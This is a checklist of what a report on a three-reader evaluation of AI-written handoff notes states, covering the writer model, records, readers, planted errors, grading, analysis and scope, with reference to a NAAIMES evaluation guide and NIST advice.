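NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, covers several of the items below. It leaves tests of agents largely to other guides but says that many of its practices apply to them. A report of a three-reader test should state:

- **The claim:** what the test was meant to find out and which kind of reader the notes should serve, as written down before the runs.
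- **The writer:** the model and version, its instructions about length and audience, and how often its history had been compacted before the handoff.
- **The records:** the full text of every version, who or what expanded the terse ones, and which phrases needed interpretation.
- **The jobs:** where they came from, how the experimenter screened them, and the rule for choosing handoff points.
- **The readers:** model versions and settings, and for people, their expertise, training, time limit and access to AI assistants.
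- **The conditions:** exactly what each reader received, including the prompt, files and tools.
- **The counts:** the number of jobs, handoff points, runs and people behind every result, including people who gave up and anyone the experimenter excluded.
- **The scores:** raw results for every reader in every condition, alongside any recovered shares, with intervals and the method used to calculate them.
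- **The effort:** steps, tokens or minutes, along with any finished work that readers repeated or undid.
- **The errors:** what kinds the experimenter planted, what evidence a reader needed to catch each one, and the rates of hits and false alarms.
- **The grading:** the scoring rules, which should be the same for all readers, and how well any automated grader agreed with people on a sample.
- **The analysis:** the original plan, every change to it, and all the comparisons made, including those that found nothing.
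- **The scope:** whether the results describe only these jobs or a wider population of similar ones, a distinction that NIST recommends making explicit because the two claims need different margins of error.
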